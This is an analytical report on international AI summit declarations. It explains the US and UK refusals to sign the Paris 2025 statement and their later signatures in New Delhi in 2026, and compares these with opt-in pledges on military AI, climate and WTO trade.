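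Britain's domestic policy also gives some support to the official account. Days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with a real interest in security. But CSIS reported rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon drop the word "safety", so the new name could also be a sign of alignment with the US. The "opportunity" half of Downing Street's explanation reflected existing plans at home. According to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, the government had commissioned an AI Opportunities Action Plan months earlier and published it in January, with the aim of making Britain an "AI Superpower" by 2030.

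Most likely, the British complaints were sincere but would not have been enough on their own to keep Britain from signing. Governments often sign vague declarations, and the UK said it agreed with much of this one. Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan all signed, so if the United States had joined them, Britain would have been the only G7 country missing, at a summit in a series it had founded. That would have been hard to justify over a lack of clarity, and the American refusal made declining much easier. This explanation does not require Britain to have followed orders from Washington or even consulted it, and it is consistent with Britain's decision to sign the smaller texts.

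### How the refusals looked in public

About 60 governments and organisations signed the declaration in Paris, but the BBC, City AM, DW and Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) all led with the US and UK's refusal to sign. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the refusals were "perhaps more significant" than the declaration itself.

This was a defensible news judgement. Several of the leading AI developers are American, and a general statement about AI means less if the government with the most direct authority over them stays out. The UK had launched the summits, and its refusal to sign also suggested a quarrel among allies. LBC said it could look like a snub to Macron.

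China's absence from the ministers' statement in Seoul had received far less attention. Landi gave it one sentence, well below the news that 27 countries and the EU had agreed. This was probably partly because readers expected China to stand apart from a group made up largely of American partners. Also, no Chinese leader gave a combative speech in Seoul, whereas Vance gave one in Paris that supplied the day's best quotations, then left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, could reply.

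Reporters covering the Paris summit contrasted China's signature with the American and British refusals to sign. Hallam opened with this contrast and wrote that China's decision had surprised some observers. CSIS introduced it with the word "notably". It should not have been very surprising, since China had signed at Bletchley and, according to Fox News, had sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris. The Paris text was also less specific about dangerous AI than the Seoul ministers' statement, which China had not signed. But the contrast made a good news story because it appeared to show China cooperating while the United States and Britain refused.

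Some press descriptions of the statement were misleading. Semafor's headline called it an "AI safety declaration", although many critics disliked it because it contained so little about safety. The Law Gazette described it as a statement "in support of AI regulation". Anyone relying on these descriptions would have thought that Britain had rejected safety or regulation, when its official complaint was that the text did too little on security and governance. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) carried an Associated Press report that described a "three-way rift" over the technology. If the three sides are the United States, Europe and China, the list of signatories does not match that description, because China and every EU member state signed the same statement.

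The sharpest criticism in Britain came from the fact-checking charity Full Fact. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said that by refusing to sign, the government "risks undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), he also called for bolder action against AI-generated misinformation and said ministers should not leave decisions about labelling it to technology companies. Signing would have done little about misinformation, since the statement has only a general sentence about it. The point about credibility is stronger, because Britain had asked 27 other countries to sign a declaration at Bletchley and would find it harder to ask again after refusing to sign France's.

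Other critics objected to the text itself. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that it failed to build on the safety commitments of previous summits and offered no tools for holding companies accountable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. A refusal could therefore please both people who wanted stronger international action on AI and people who wanted less of it. UKAI liked the British decision because it doubted that the summit had balanced environmental concerns against the industry's need for energy.

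Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the refusals should not overshadow what the summit had delivered, such as the sustainability coalition and the new public-interest AI foundation. He said the money France had moved, the EU's support for it, the backing for open source tools and the plans for sharing public bodies' data were all "far more important than the communique". He may prove right about practical results, but that does not help a host much on the last day of a summit, when journalists have the list of signatories in front of them.

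### What a host can do about an expected refusal

France had several days' warning that the United States might not sign. A host in that position can reopen the text, offer the reluctant government something else, delay publication, or go ahead without that government's signature.

Reopening the text works best when the objectors want the same change, and in Paris they apparently did not. The United States reportedly wanted language on the environment and multilateral cooperation removed, while Britain said it wanted more practical detail on governance and more on national security. Removing the language the US opposed would not have addressed Britain's stated complaint, and a stronger section on governance might have made the US even less likely to sign. Dozens of governments that had already cleared the wording would also have had to review each change. France could perhaps have won over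 Britain by adding a paragraph on security, but only if Britain's stated reasons were the decisive ones.

A separate text can give a government a way to take part without accepting the main one. The UK did this by signing the texts on sustainability and cybersecurity. The US did not, possibly in part because of the subjects. Vance told the summit that America wanted to work with other countries and spoke at length about jobs, energy and competition. The US might have signed a short statement on those subjects, though France is not known to have offered one. But an alternative also makes it easier to refuse the main text, and some governments that would have signed it reluctantly may sign only the alternative.

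A host that wants to delay publication has to do so before the refusal becomes public. LBC reported that Downing Street was still declining to comment in the early afternoon of 11 February. By about five o'clock, its explanation for not signing was in the press. The Élysée said that countries could still join in the following hours, but by then Britain could have signed only by abandoning a position that the prime minister's office had just defended in public. A quiet delay of a day or two might have helped if the remaining disagreement was small. It would probably have made no difference to the Americans, who reportedly objected to much of the text and even its title.

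Hosts that go ahead without an objecting government keep the wording that the other governments want. South Korea and the UK did this in Seoul with little downside. France got more bad headlines for doing it in Paris, but kept the passages on the environment and the UN.

A host that expects a refusal could also borrow a practice from the United Nations, where states often give a short explanation of their vote. It could invite any government that attended but did not sign to submit a paragraph for publication beside the list of signatories. In Paris, Britain would have had to decide whether to name the wording it disliked, and the United States could have confirmed or corrected the press reports. Some governments would decline to explain themselves, and others might use the space to make a speech. A host may also not want to publicize objections to its own text, but journalists will ask about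 the missing names anyway. In Paris, they had to look for the American answer in a general speech about the administration's AI policy.

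## Gaining signatures: the Paris and New Delhi texts compared

The United States and the United Kingdom both signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, a year after declining to sign in Paris. China signed both texts. The wording changed a lot in that year, which probably made an American signature possible. Relations between Washington and New Delhi also improved, which gave the US a reason to sign. The British signature is harder to explain from the text, because the New Delhi declaration has even less than the Paris statement on the two subjects Britain had complained about.

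### What the signatories agreed in each city

The version of the Paris statement that the Élysée published has six numbered paragraphs. The signatories set out six priorities: wider access to AI, AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and coordinated international governance. They then described the public-interest platform, discussions on AI and energy, and a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs. The remaining paragraphs cover governance, safety and future meetings.

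The New Delhi declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, has a preamble, seven themed sections and a conclusion. Each section pairs general remarks about AI with at least one voluntary project. The section on access has a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, and the one on economic growth has a collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy. Other projects include shared tools for making AI trustworthy, a network of scientific institutions, principles for retraining workers, and guidance on energy-efficient AI.

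The two texts are about the same length and cover some of the same subjects, but they differ on most of the points governments argued about in Paris.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other international work | Eight bodies named, including the UN and the OECD | "existing international and other initiatives" |
| Global governance | Support for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel | No mention |
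| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based"; references to human rights law and gender equality | No mention |
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" in the title and four times in the text | Word absent; affordability and access instead |
| Environment | AI "sustainable for people and the planet" | "energy efficient AI systems" |
| Market concentration | Something to avoid | No mention |
| Safety | A paragraph on "Trust and Safety", with praise for Bletchley and Seoul | A section on "Secure and Trusted AI"; no mention of earlier summits |
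| National control | Countries' "ownership of their transition strategies" | "respecting national sovereignty" and "respecting national laws" |
| Industry | A note of the companies' earlier voluntary commitments | The importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" |

Some of the Paris subjects reappeared in the New Delhi text under other names. The New Delhi signatories did not use the word "inclusive", but they recognised the importance of making AI resources affordable for all countries, which is much of what inclusion meant in Paris. Energy efficiency replaced the broader subject of the environment. An efficient system uses less power for each task, but total consumption can still rise if people run many more tasks. A government that wants to build far more power stations for AI can therefore support efficiency.

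The treatment of jobs changed in a similar way. The Paris signatories wanted to study working conditions and promote "social dialogue", which usually means talks between employers, unions and governments. The New Delhi signatories concentrated on training people for an AI economy.

The New Delhi text also drops other subjects. It does not contain the words "governance", "risk", "safety" or "human rights". It discusses security, but its only hint of danger is a remark that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important. It also omits the Paris promise to keep addressing AI's effects on the reliability of information.

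The difference on sovereignty is smaller than it looks. The Paris signatories also accepted that countries should own their strategies and that open AI models should comply with each country's rules. But the Paris text balanced this with two references to "international frameworks", which have no equivalent in the New Delhi text.

### Counting the verbs

Counting verbs gives a rough check on how much each group of governments promised. A verb counts only where the signatories are its subject, as "we" or "participants". "Will", "commit" and "plan to" count as promises, as do "remain committed" and "reaffirmed their commitment". "Recognize", "note" and "take note" count as observations. The count excludes forms such as "noting".

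| | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 58 states and 2 organisations | 90 states and 2 organisations |
| "Will" | 1 | 1 |
| "Commit" | 1 | 1 |
| "Plan to" | 0 | 0 |
| **All promises** | **2** | **2** |
| "Note" or "take note" | 2 | 6 |
| "Recognize" | 2 | 6 |
| **All observations** | **4** | **12** |
| Uses of the word "voluntary" | 1 | 10 |

The New Delhi text contains three times as many observations as the Paris text, but the same number of promises. The Paris text had hardly any promises to remove, so removing them cannot explain how India gained signatures. India's text differs mainly in its subjects and in how often the word "voluntary" appears. The word has no legal effect, because the text creates no duties anyway, but it gives a government an easy answer to complaints at home that it has accepted foreign rules.

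The count gives every promise equal weight, although some are easier to check than others. In Paris the participants restated their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, and anyone can check whether both now exist. The General Assembly had confirmed the panel's 40 members by the end of the New Delhi summit, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). In New Delhi the signatories promised to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and to remain committed to "advancing our shared aspirations". It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a government had broken either promise.

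The count also misses work that the signatories described as already under way, such as the Paris platform. The rule about subjects matters because a plain search for "will" finds three uses in Paris and four in New Delhi, and most of them are not about what the signatories would do. The New Delhi text says, for example, that today's choices "will shape" the world of future generations.

A signature count also can't show why anyone signed. The Paris and New Delhi summits had different hosts and dates and took place in different political circumstances, and their texts used different verbs. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The reported objections to the Paris text are more useful because they identify the wording that mattered to particular governments.

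### The wording and the United States

The New Delhi text avoids nearly everything that the US was reported to have disliked in Paris. Press accounts listed the UN, the environment, diversity and multilateral language, and Alliance News mentioned concern about the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "UN", "environment", "diversity", "multilateral", "sustainable" or "inclusive". It still uses "international cooperation" twice, so either the US never objected to that phrase or it could accept it in a text with no UN process attached.

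Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and headed the American delegation, confirmed some of these objections in public. In his speech to the summit, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for centralised control. He also criticised by name the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had committed themselves to starting, for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The US could hardly have endorsed the Paris wording in New Delhi while the head of its delegation was making these criticisms.

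Kratsios also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and added that governance "must be local". He told other governments that looking after their people did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The declaration creates no duties and includes respect for national sovereignty, so it does not sacrifice self-determination. But many people would call it symbolic, which makes the American signature somewhat inconsistent with the speech.

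Other parts of the text suited the US. MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication, noted that the passage on "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation" matches the administration's positions. The emphasis on access also had commercial appeal for the US. Kratsios argued that developing countries lacked money and technical skills for AI, and offered American financing, volunteers and export packages. India could read "democratizing AI resources" as a fairer distribution of computing power, and the US as a larger market for American chips and models.

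The Brookings commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even while the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That seems right, but the openness is modest because the New Delhi text required little cooperation.

The US also had more time to make its views known than it had in Paris, because the Trump administration was in office for the whole of India's drafting period. The draft of 10 February already contained all ten uses of "voluntary", so if the US made them a condition of signing, the two governments had settled this before the summit. No published account confirms such an agreement.

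### A better relationship with India

The US had political reasons to give India a success. The two countries had just reached an interim trade framework. In early February, President Trump announced that he would cut tariffs on Indian goods from 25% to 18%, according to Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*. He would also remove a further 25% charge he had imposed over India's purchases of Russian oil, after Prime Minister Modi agreed to stop them.

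On 20 February, at the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to make supplies of computer chips and other technology less dependent on China. Its members already included Japan, South Korea, the UK and Israel. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, called India's entry "strategic" and "essential", Roy reported. An American refusal to sign Modi's declaration the day after the ceremony would have undermined this show of partnership.

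The delegation had come largely to do this kind of business. Besides Kratsios and Gor, it included an under secretary of state and an under secretary of commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

The US also obtained a text much closer to its own views. In a joint statement with India, quoted in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement India and the US emerging as key strategic partners*, the two governments wanted to move "beyond the paralysis of fear" and planned a global approach to AI that would be "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". NDTV's *India US unveil ambitious AI pact to shape global tech order* reported that the first of the statement's three areas of cooperation was "pro-innovation regulation". Because the joint statement recorded its real position, the US had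 less need to worry about the general declaration. It signed both texts in New Delhi, whereas Britain had used the smaller Paris agreements to soften its refusal of the main one.

Since then the US has concentrated on its own groups. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* has a version for several countries, which replaces "unapologetically friendly" with an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". In June 2026 India was one of 35 countries in an American-led push on AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). In November it signed a San Francisco Declaration on the same subject with the US and eight others, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

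Good relations with India explain why the US wanted to sign something in New Delhi, but not why it would join a list that included China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, or why those governments would join it. They could all sign only a text that none of them minded. China's case supports this. On 20 February India joined a group meant to reduce dependence on Chinese manufacturing, and the next day it announced China among the signatories. techUK (2026), a British industry body, noted that China was largely absent from the summit, partly because of the Chinese New Year. China had sent few people and had just seen its host join a rival's alliance, so it was unlikely to sign a text that would burden it in any way.

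### What India wanted

India had its own reasons for writing less about governance, so not every omission should be treated as an American victory. Before the summit, an Indian official argued in a speech published by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN that for billions of people the question was now whether AI improves healthcare, farming and public services, rather than whether AI frameworks exist. India was also the first developing country to host the series, and a long passage on the dangers of the most advanced models would have suited it less than it had suited Britain in 2023.

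But India's own preferences do not explain why the declaration lacks words about fairness. *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), an article in the government magazine New India Samachar, describes India's cause as AI for all, "based on equity, access, and global cooperation". The declaration includes access and cooperation but omits equity, which Kratsios had attacked by name. Since India used the word afterwards, it probably left it out to accommodate another government, most likely the US.

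It is debatable whether India gave up much to get the long list of signatories it wanted, including the largest AI powers. If it had kept "inclusive", "equity" and a reference to the UN, the United States would probably not have signed, but most of the others would have, much as happened in Paris.

### The British signature

Britain thought the Paris statement had too little on global governance and national security. The New Delhi text has even less on both. It does not address global governance, and its security section covers the security of AI systems and does not mention national security. In the letter explaining the Paris refusal, Twycross also said that British AI legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security", which the New Delhi signatories did not propose.

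The case is stronger if it starts from Downing Street's other complaint, that the Paris statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", because the New Delhi declaration had a section on each. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026), published as the summit began, described AI as a source of growth, jobs and better public services, which is close to the declaration's tone. But in the same press release, Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy called for "robust and fair safety standards that protect us all", which the declaration does not contain.

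The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights four days after India announced the signatories. The transcript in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains no question about the signature, but Narayan did talk about the summit. He said that since Bletchley the conversation had moved from abstract, long-term questions to people's daily experience, which he called "a very helpful shift". He gave child safety and violence against women and girls as examples of present-day harm. He had discussed both with India and other governments, but neither is in the declaration.

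A committee member asked about rumours that Britain's wish for a technology deal with the US was weakening its ties with other countries. Narayan replied that the US was "a very key ally" but that he had also met ministers from India, Australia, France and Norway in New Delhi. That is a fair answer about diplomacy in general, but it does not show whether Britain would have signed if the US had refused.

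Britain had other reasons to please India. Its government called the two countries "natural tech partners" and pointed to £1.3 billion of Indian investment announced during the prime minister's visit to Mumbai in October 2025. With the US and the rest of the G7 signing, a British refusal would have stood out and annoyed the host for little benefit.

Britain and the US made the same choice at both summits, even though the New Delhi text, which Britain signed, did less to meet its published objections than the Paris text, which it refused. This makes it more likely that the American position mattered to the British decision in Paris, but doesn't prove it. Ministers changed between the two summits, and a government may sign one host's weak text and refuse another's because it values the two relationships differently.

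### Reactions to the declaration

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Khaleej Times. She thought US support, after the country had declined to sign in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and would not meaningfully protect the public. Amnesty International similarly complained that the rhetoric had not led to substantive commitments on governance, techUK reported.

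The criticism that the text is generic is hard to dispute. The inference from the American signature is weaker, since every EU member state signed too. The EU has the strictest general AI law of any large economy. Governments with opposite views on regulation could all accept the text because it hardly touches regulation. On 20 February the European Commission said its endorsement reaffirmed the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Kratsios rejected global governance the same day, though the US endorsed the same text.

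Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute objected that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control over AI. He told Fortune that people in the corridors had talked about these subjects "with greater urgency than ever" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Nolan added that the signatories had avoided the question of who controls AI. The US and China together have roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and a text about sharing AI's benefits was unlikely to dwell on that if both were to sign it.

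The computer scientist Stuart Russell was milder. According to Khaleej Times, he told the AFP news agency that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that governments should build binding ones on top of them. It is unclear how much of this praise was for the declaration, because Nolan quotes him making nearly the same point about a separate set of company pledges. Under those pledges, AI developers agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them better in under-represented languages. Both pledges are more specific than anything the governments promised.

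Several accounts made the New Delhi declaration sound stronger than it is. Nolan listed ethical safeguards and transparency among its ambitions, but the text contains neither "ethical" nor "transparency". techUK said its opening principle "explicitly rejects" the concentration of AI in a few states or companies. The signatories wrote that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares the benefits, but unlike the Paris signatories, they did not mention concentration. Readers may have expected these things because earlier AI summit texts contained them.

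The Indian government answered its critics by pointing to the list of signatories. News On AIR, the state broadcaster, described a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good. When the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the total, he singled out the US, the UK, Canada, China, Denmark and Germany, according to Metro Vaartha's *86 nations, two int'l organisations sign AI Impact Summit declaration*. On this view, getting rivals to agree that every country should have access to AI was an achievement in itself.

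This view has some merit. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Israel and Iran, at a time when few international texts could have won all four signatures. The signatories also recognised that affordable access to AI is "critical to enabling all countries" to develop and use it, and poorer countries can quote that sentence in later negotiations. The government magazine's headline that "the world" adopted the declaration is an exaggeration, since fewer than half of the UN's 193 members signed.

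The case would be stronger if the signatories had agreed to provide some of the access. In the declaration they took note of a charter, but none promised money, chips or computing time. Individual governments made the practical offers in New Delhi. Without needing the declaration, Britain announced support for a computing centre at the University of Cape Town and for work on 40 African languages, and the US announced its financing programmes.

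## How opt-in pledges have fared on other subjects

Four AI summits are too few to judge the opt-in format by. Governments have also used it for military AI, climate and trade, and some of those pledges are old enough to have results.

### Three summits on military AI

The closest comparison is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in February 2023. Each summit has ended with an opt-in declaration.

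The first REAIM summit on military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action with 25 points. In most of them, supporters recognised a problem or invited others to work on it. One of the firmer lines is a promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for military decisions made with AI (REAIM, 2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states in support, including the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Courthouse News counted 60 and reported that another 20 governments had attended without signing. The Dutch foreign minister said there were already "more than 60" (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*).

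The second summit took place in Seoul in September 2024, four months after the AI summit there. Its Blueprint for Action went further on several subjects. Supporters called it "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and they encouraged legal reviews and measures to build trust between states (REAIM (2024)). The blueprint uses the word "commit" in three paragraphs, but only to promise more discussion, dialogue and help for countries with less expertise. Sixty-one states supported the blueprint (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024)).

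China attended but did not sign, and neither did India or Israel. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives two possible reasons for China's decision. Beijing may not have wanted to slow its military use of AI while competing with the United States, and it prefers UN-led frameworks to ones it considers Western. The second reason is better supported, because China used the ministers' meeting to promote its own Global Initiative for AI Governance and had just won support for a UN resolution.

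China refused to endorse the Blueprint but later accepted the main idea of its nuclear clause in a bilateral statement. In November 2024, two months after the summit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, only 35 signed its Pathways to Action on the last day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. The United States and China were not among them. Others joined later, as also happened after the Paris and New Delhi summits. By late February, 40 had signed, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's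 Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Governments attending | About 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Signatories at the close | About 60 | 61 | 35 |
| Share of those attending | About 75% | 64% | 41% |
| Latest count | – | – | 45 (53%) |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
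| China | Yes | No | No |

The shares are approximate. The attendance figure for The Hague is the sum of the 60 governments that had signed and the 20 that had not. For Seoul, DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) put the number that declined at about 30, although 61 signatories out of 96 attendees would leave 35.

### Did more specific wording cost signatures?

The A Coruña text is the most practical of the three. It invites governments to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, write testing requirements into their procurement rules and name a national official responsible for the subject (REAIM). An outsider could check whether a country had appointed such an official, but could check almost nothing in the Call to Action that way. The text still leaves governments a lot of discretion. It addresses its invitations to all stakeholders "as applicable",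 and many paragraphs begin with "encourage", "consider" or "promote".

Some people close to the talks thought the detail put governments off. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned in Seoul that "by going too fast, too soon" the organisers risked losing many countries. At the same summit, however, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, wanted more concrete steps and said that "we will never have the whole world on board".

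The numbers only partly fit this explanation. The Blueprint was more specific than the Call to Action but had about as many signatories, although a smaller share of the governments present signed it and China, which had signed the Call to Action, did not. Signatures fell steeply in A Coruña, even though the drafters had weakened the text in one respect by dropping the clause on nuclear weapons. RSIS found the omission unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear risks or abstained. If specific wording were all that mattered, removing the clause should have won back some signatures.

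Politics had also changed between the two summits. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about where it would lead, made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentioned the dispute over Greenland in the preceding weeks and the summit's long delay from its original date in 2025. The American government that signed in Seoul had since left office. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government sees the case for restrictions but fears that its adversaries will not accept them. That fear may have grown as military AI improved, regardless of how the text was worded.

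By the latest count, 22 of the 27 EU member states had signed, all but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. Four of those five border Russia, which may have made them especially reluctant to limit their own forces or to differ from Washington, though Finland and Norway also border Russia and both signed.

The United States and China said little to explain why they declined to join the declaration on military AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes China's representative as promising to "strengthen communication and exchanges with all countries", but that is not a reason for declining. It also quotes a Beijing Daily reporter who attributed the American decision to a refusal to accept binding rules, but the text was not binding.

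Two weeks after A Coruña, also in February 2026, the United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration, a much more general text that attracted 90 states. This suggests that neither government was refusing all opt-in texts at the time. The comparison does not isolate the effect of specific wording, because the New Delhi text also had a different subject and host. More specific texts probably do lose signatories, but the REAIM series cannot show how many, and the change of government in Washington may have mattered as much as the wording.

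One result of the series does not depend on how many governments signed. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, the second of which called for a three-day exchange among states in Geneva. The two hosts used the summits to develop ideas and the UN to present them to governments that had stayed away. RSIS nevertheless argued that any fourth summit should spend less effort on outcome documents and more on putting the existing ones into practice.

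### The 2021 climate declaration in Seoul

South Korea had already found that an opt-in declaration can be awkward for the host. In May 2021 it held a largely online summit of P4G, a partnership of governments, companies and civil society groups working on green growth. Sixty-seven leaders and heads of international organisations took part, and the summit ended with a Seoul Declaration, unrelated to the AI text of the same name.

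Almost three months later, the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo reported that the UK, Germany, the European Union, the UN and others had not signed. Lee, in *Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, wrote that seven were reported to have refused. All four named had taken part. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30–31 May 2021* (2021) records video messages from Boris Johnson, Angela Merkel, the European Council president Charles Michel and the UN secretary-general António Guterres.

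The refusals stayed out of the news for so long partly because of how the host published the declaration. *2021 P4G 정상회의 '서울선언문'* (Kim, 2021) reproduced the text on the closing night. It uses "we" throughout and has no list of names, so a reader would have assumed that everyone had agreed. In Paris, journalists had a list on the last day and noticed the missing countries within hours.

Published accounts do not give the refusing governments' reasons. They most likely objected to the wording on coal. The signatories agreed to stop public financing for coal plants abroad, but only to "encourage to look for approaches to phase out existing coal", which does not commit them to closing any plants. The UK was then co-chairing, with Canada, an alliance of governments that wanted to move away from coal power, and was about to host the UN climate conference, COP26, so it had good reason not to endorse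 such weak wording. But Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, which also had ambitious climate policies, all signed. The EU may also have had trouble completing its approval procedure in time.

Seoul National University Asia Center's *한국 녹색외교의 미래* (2021) records a talk that the chief organiser, Ambassador Yoo Yeon-chul, gave ten days after the summit. He said it had been difficult to bring in the United States and China together, and acknowledged that "encourage" was a rather weak word. He thought the wording was worth accepting because China had never before supported a declaration on reducing coal power.

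When the refusals became public, South Korea's foreign ministry made much the same case. It said the declaration reflected the positions of rich and poor countries "in a balanced way" and had the support of 39 countries, including the two largest emitters (Yonhap's *Gov’t dismisses media criticism on P4G climate summit* (2021)). WRI's *Outcomes From P4G Seoul Summit Will Support Climate Action in Developing Countries* (2021) gives the number as 38. The president's office called the declaration "the middle ground". The ministry also described it as a political declaration adopted under the host's leadership, which comes close to admitting that South Korea had written the text and invited others to join.

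The UK chose firmer wording at COP26 that November. Nearly four dozen countries signed its Global Coal to Clean Power Transition Statement, which covered only coal, but Australia and the two largest emitters, the United States and China, did not (Common Dreams' *If Fighting Climate Crisis Is Goal, Critics Say COP26 Coal Reduction Deal* (2021)). Within the previous six months, South Korea had put a softer text on the same problem to roughly the same governments, and had won over the United States and China but not the UK or Germany.

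The UK COP26 Presidency's *End of Coal in Sight at COP26* (2021) reported that at least 23 countries had made new commitments to phase out coal power, including five of the 20 largest users of coal power. Extinction Rebellion complained that the deal allowed coal to continue for nearly 20 more years and that major countries had refused to sign.

### The Global Methane Pledge

The Global Methane Pledge has a numerical target, which most opt-in declarations lack, so it is a better test of whether such texts change anything. The United States and the European Union launched it at COP26 to limit emissions of methane, a greenhouse gas that escapes from oil and gas wells, coal mines, farms and landfill sites. Participants agreed to work together to cut global methane emissions from human activity by at least 30% from 2020 levels by 2030.

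More than 100 countries joined the Global Methane Pledge at its launch, and about 160 had joined by 2025. China, India and Russia, all among the largest methane emitters, stayed out. The target is collective, so no participant has its own share to meet. A country can join, do very little and blame the others for the shortfall.

Methane emissions have not fallen so far. The UN Environment Programme's *Global Methane Status Report 2025* projected that under existing laws they would be about 5% higher in 2030 than in 2020. If governments carried out everything in their national climate and methane plans, emissions would instead be about 8% lower, which is about a quarter of the promised cut.

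Membership in the pledge is a poor guide to what a government is doing about methane. The EU adopted a regulation in 2024 that requires oil, gas and coal companies to measure their methane emissions and repair leaks. In the United States, Congress created a charge on methane from oil and gas in 2022 but in 2025 postponed it until 2034. China published a national methane plan in 2023 without joining the pledge, though the plan set no overall target for reducing emissions.

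The pledge probably helped put methane on the agenda. Many governments had paid it little attention before 2021, and a shared target gave officials a reason to write plans and donors a reason to pay for them. The target also lets outsiders measure how far behind the participants are. The International Energy Agency does this every year for the energy sector, and in 2025 it estimated that emissions there were about 80% higher than governments had reported to the UN. Independent figures like this make the 30% target useful, because they prevent governments from claiming success based on their own records.

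### Trade agreements among some WTO members

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a group of members went ahead without the objectors and later needed their consent. The WTO has 166 members and normally decides by consensus. In December 2017, groups of members announced talks among themselves on several subjects. They called these talks joint statement initiatives, and any member could take part.

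The groups have finished three substantial texts. In December 2021, 67 members concluded one on domestic regulation of services, which covers, for example, how governments license foreign professionals. In early 2024, more than 120 members finalized an agreement to make investment procedures simpler and more transparent. Talks on electronic commerce produced a settled text in July 2024, but the United States, which had taken part, did not support it.

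The outcome depended on whether a group needed the consent of every WTO member. Participants in the services group could write the new commitments into their own national schedules, the lists in which each member records its promises. The investment group wanted to add to the WTO's rulebook an agreement that would bind only those who joined it, which requires a consensus of all members under the WTO's founding treaty. India and South Africa were among those that refused consent at the 2024 ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi, although the agreement would have placed no obligations on them.

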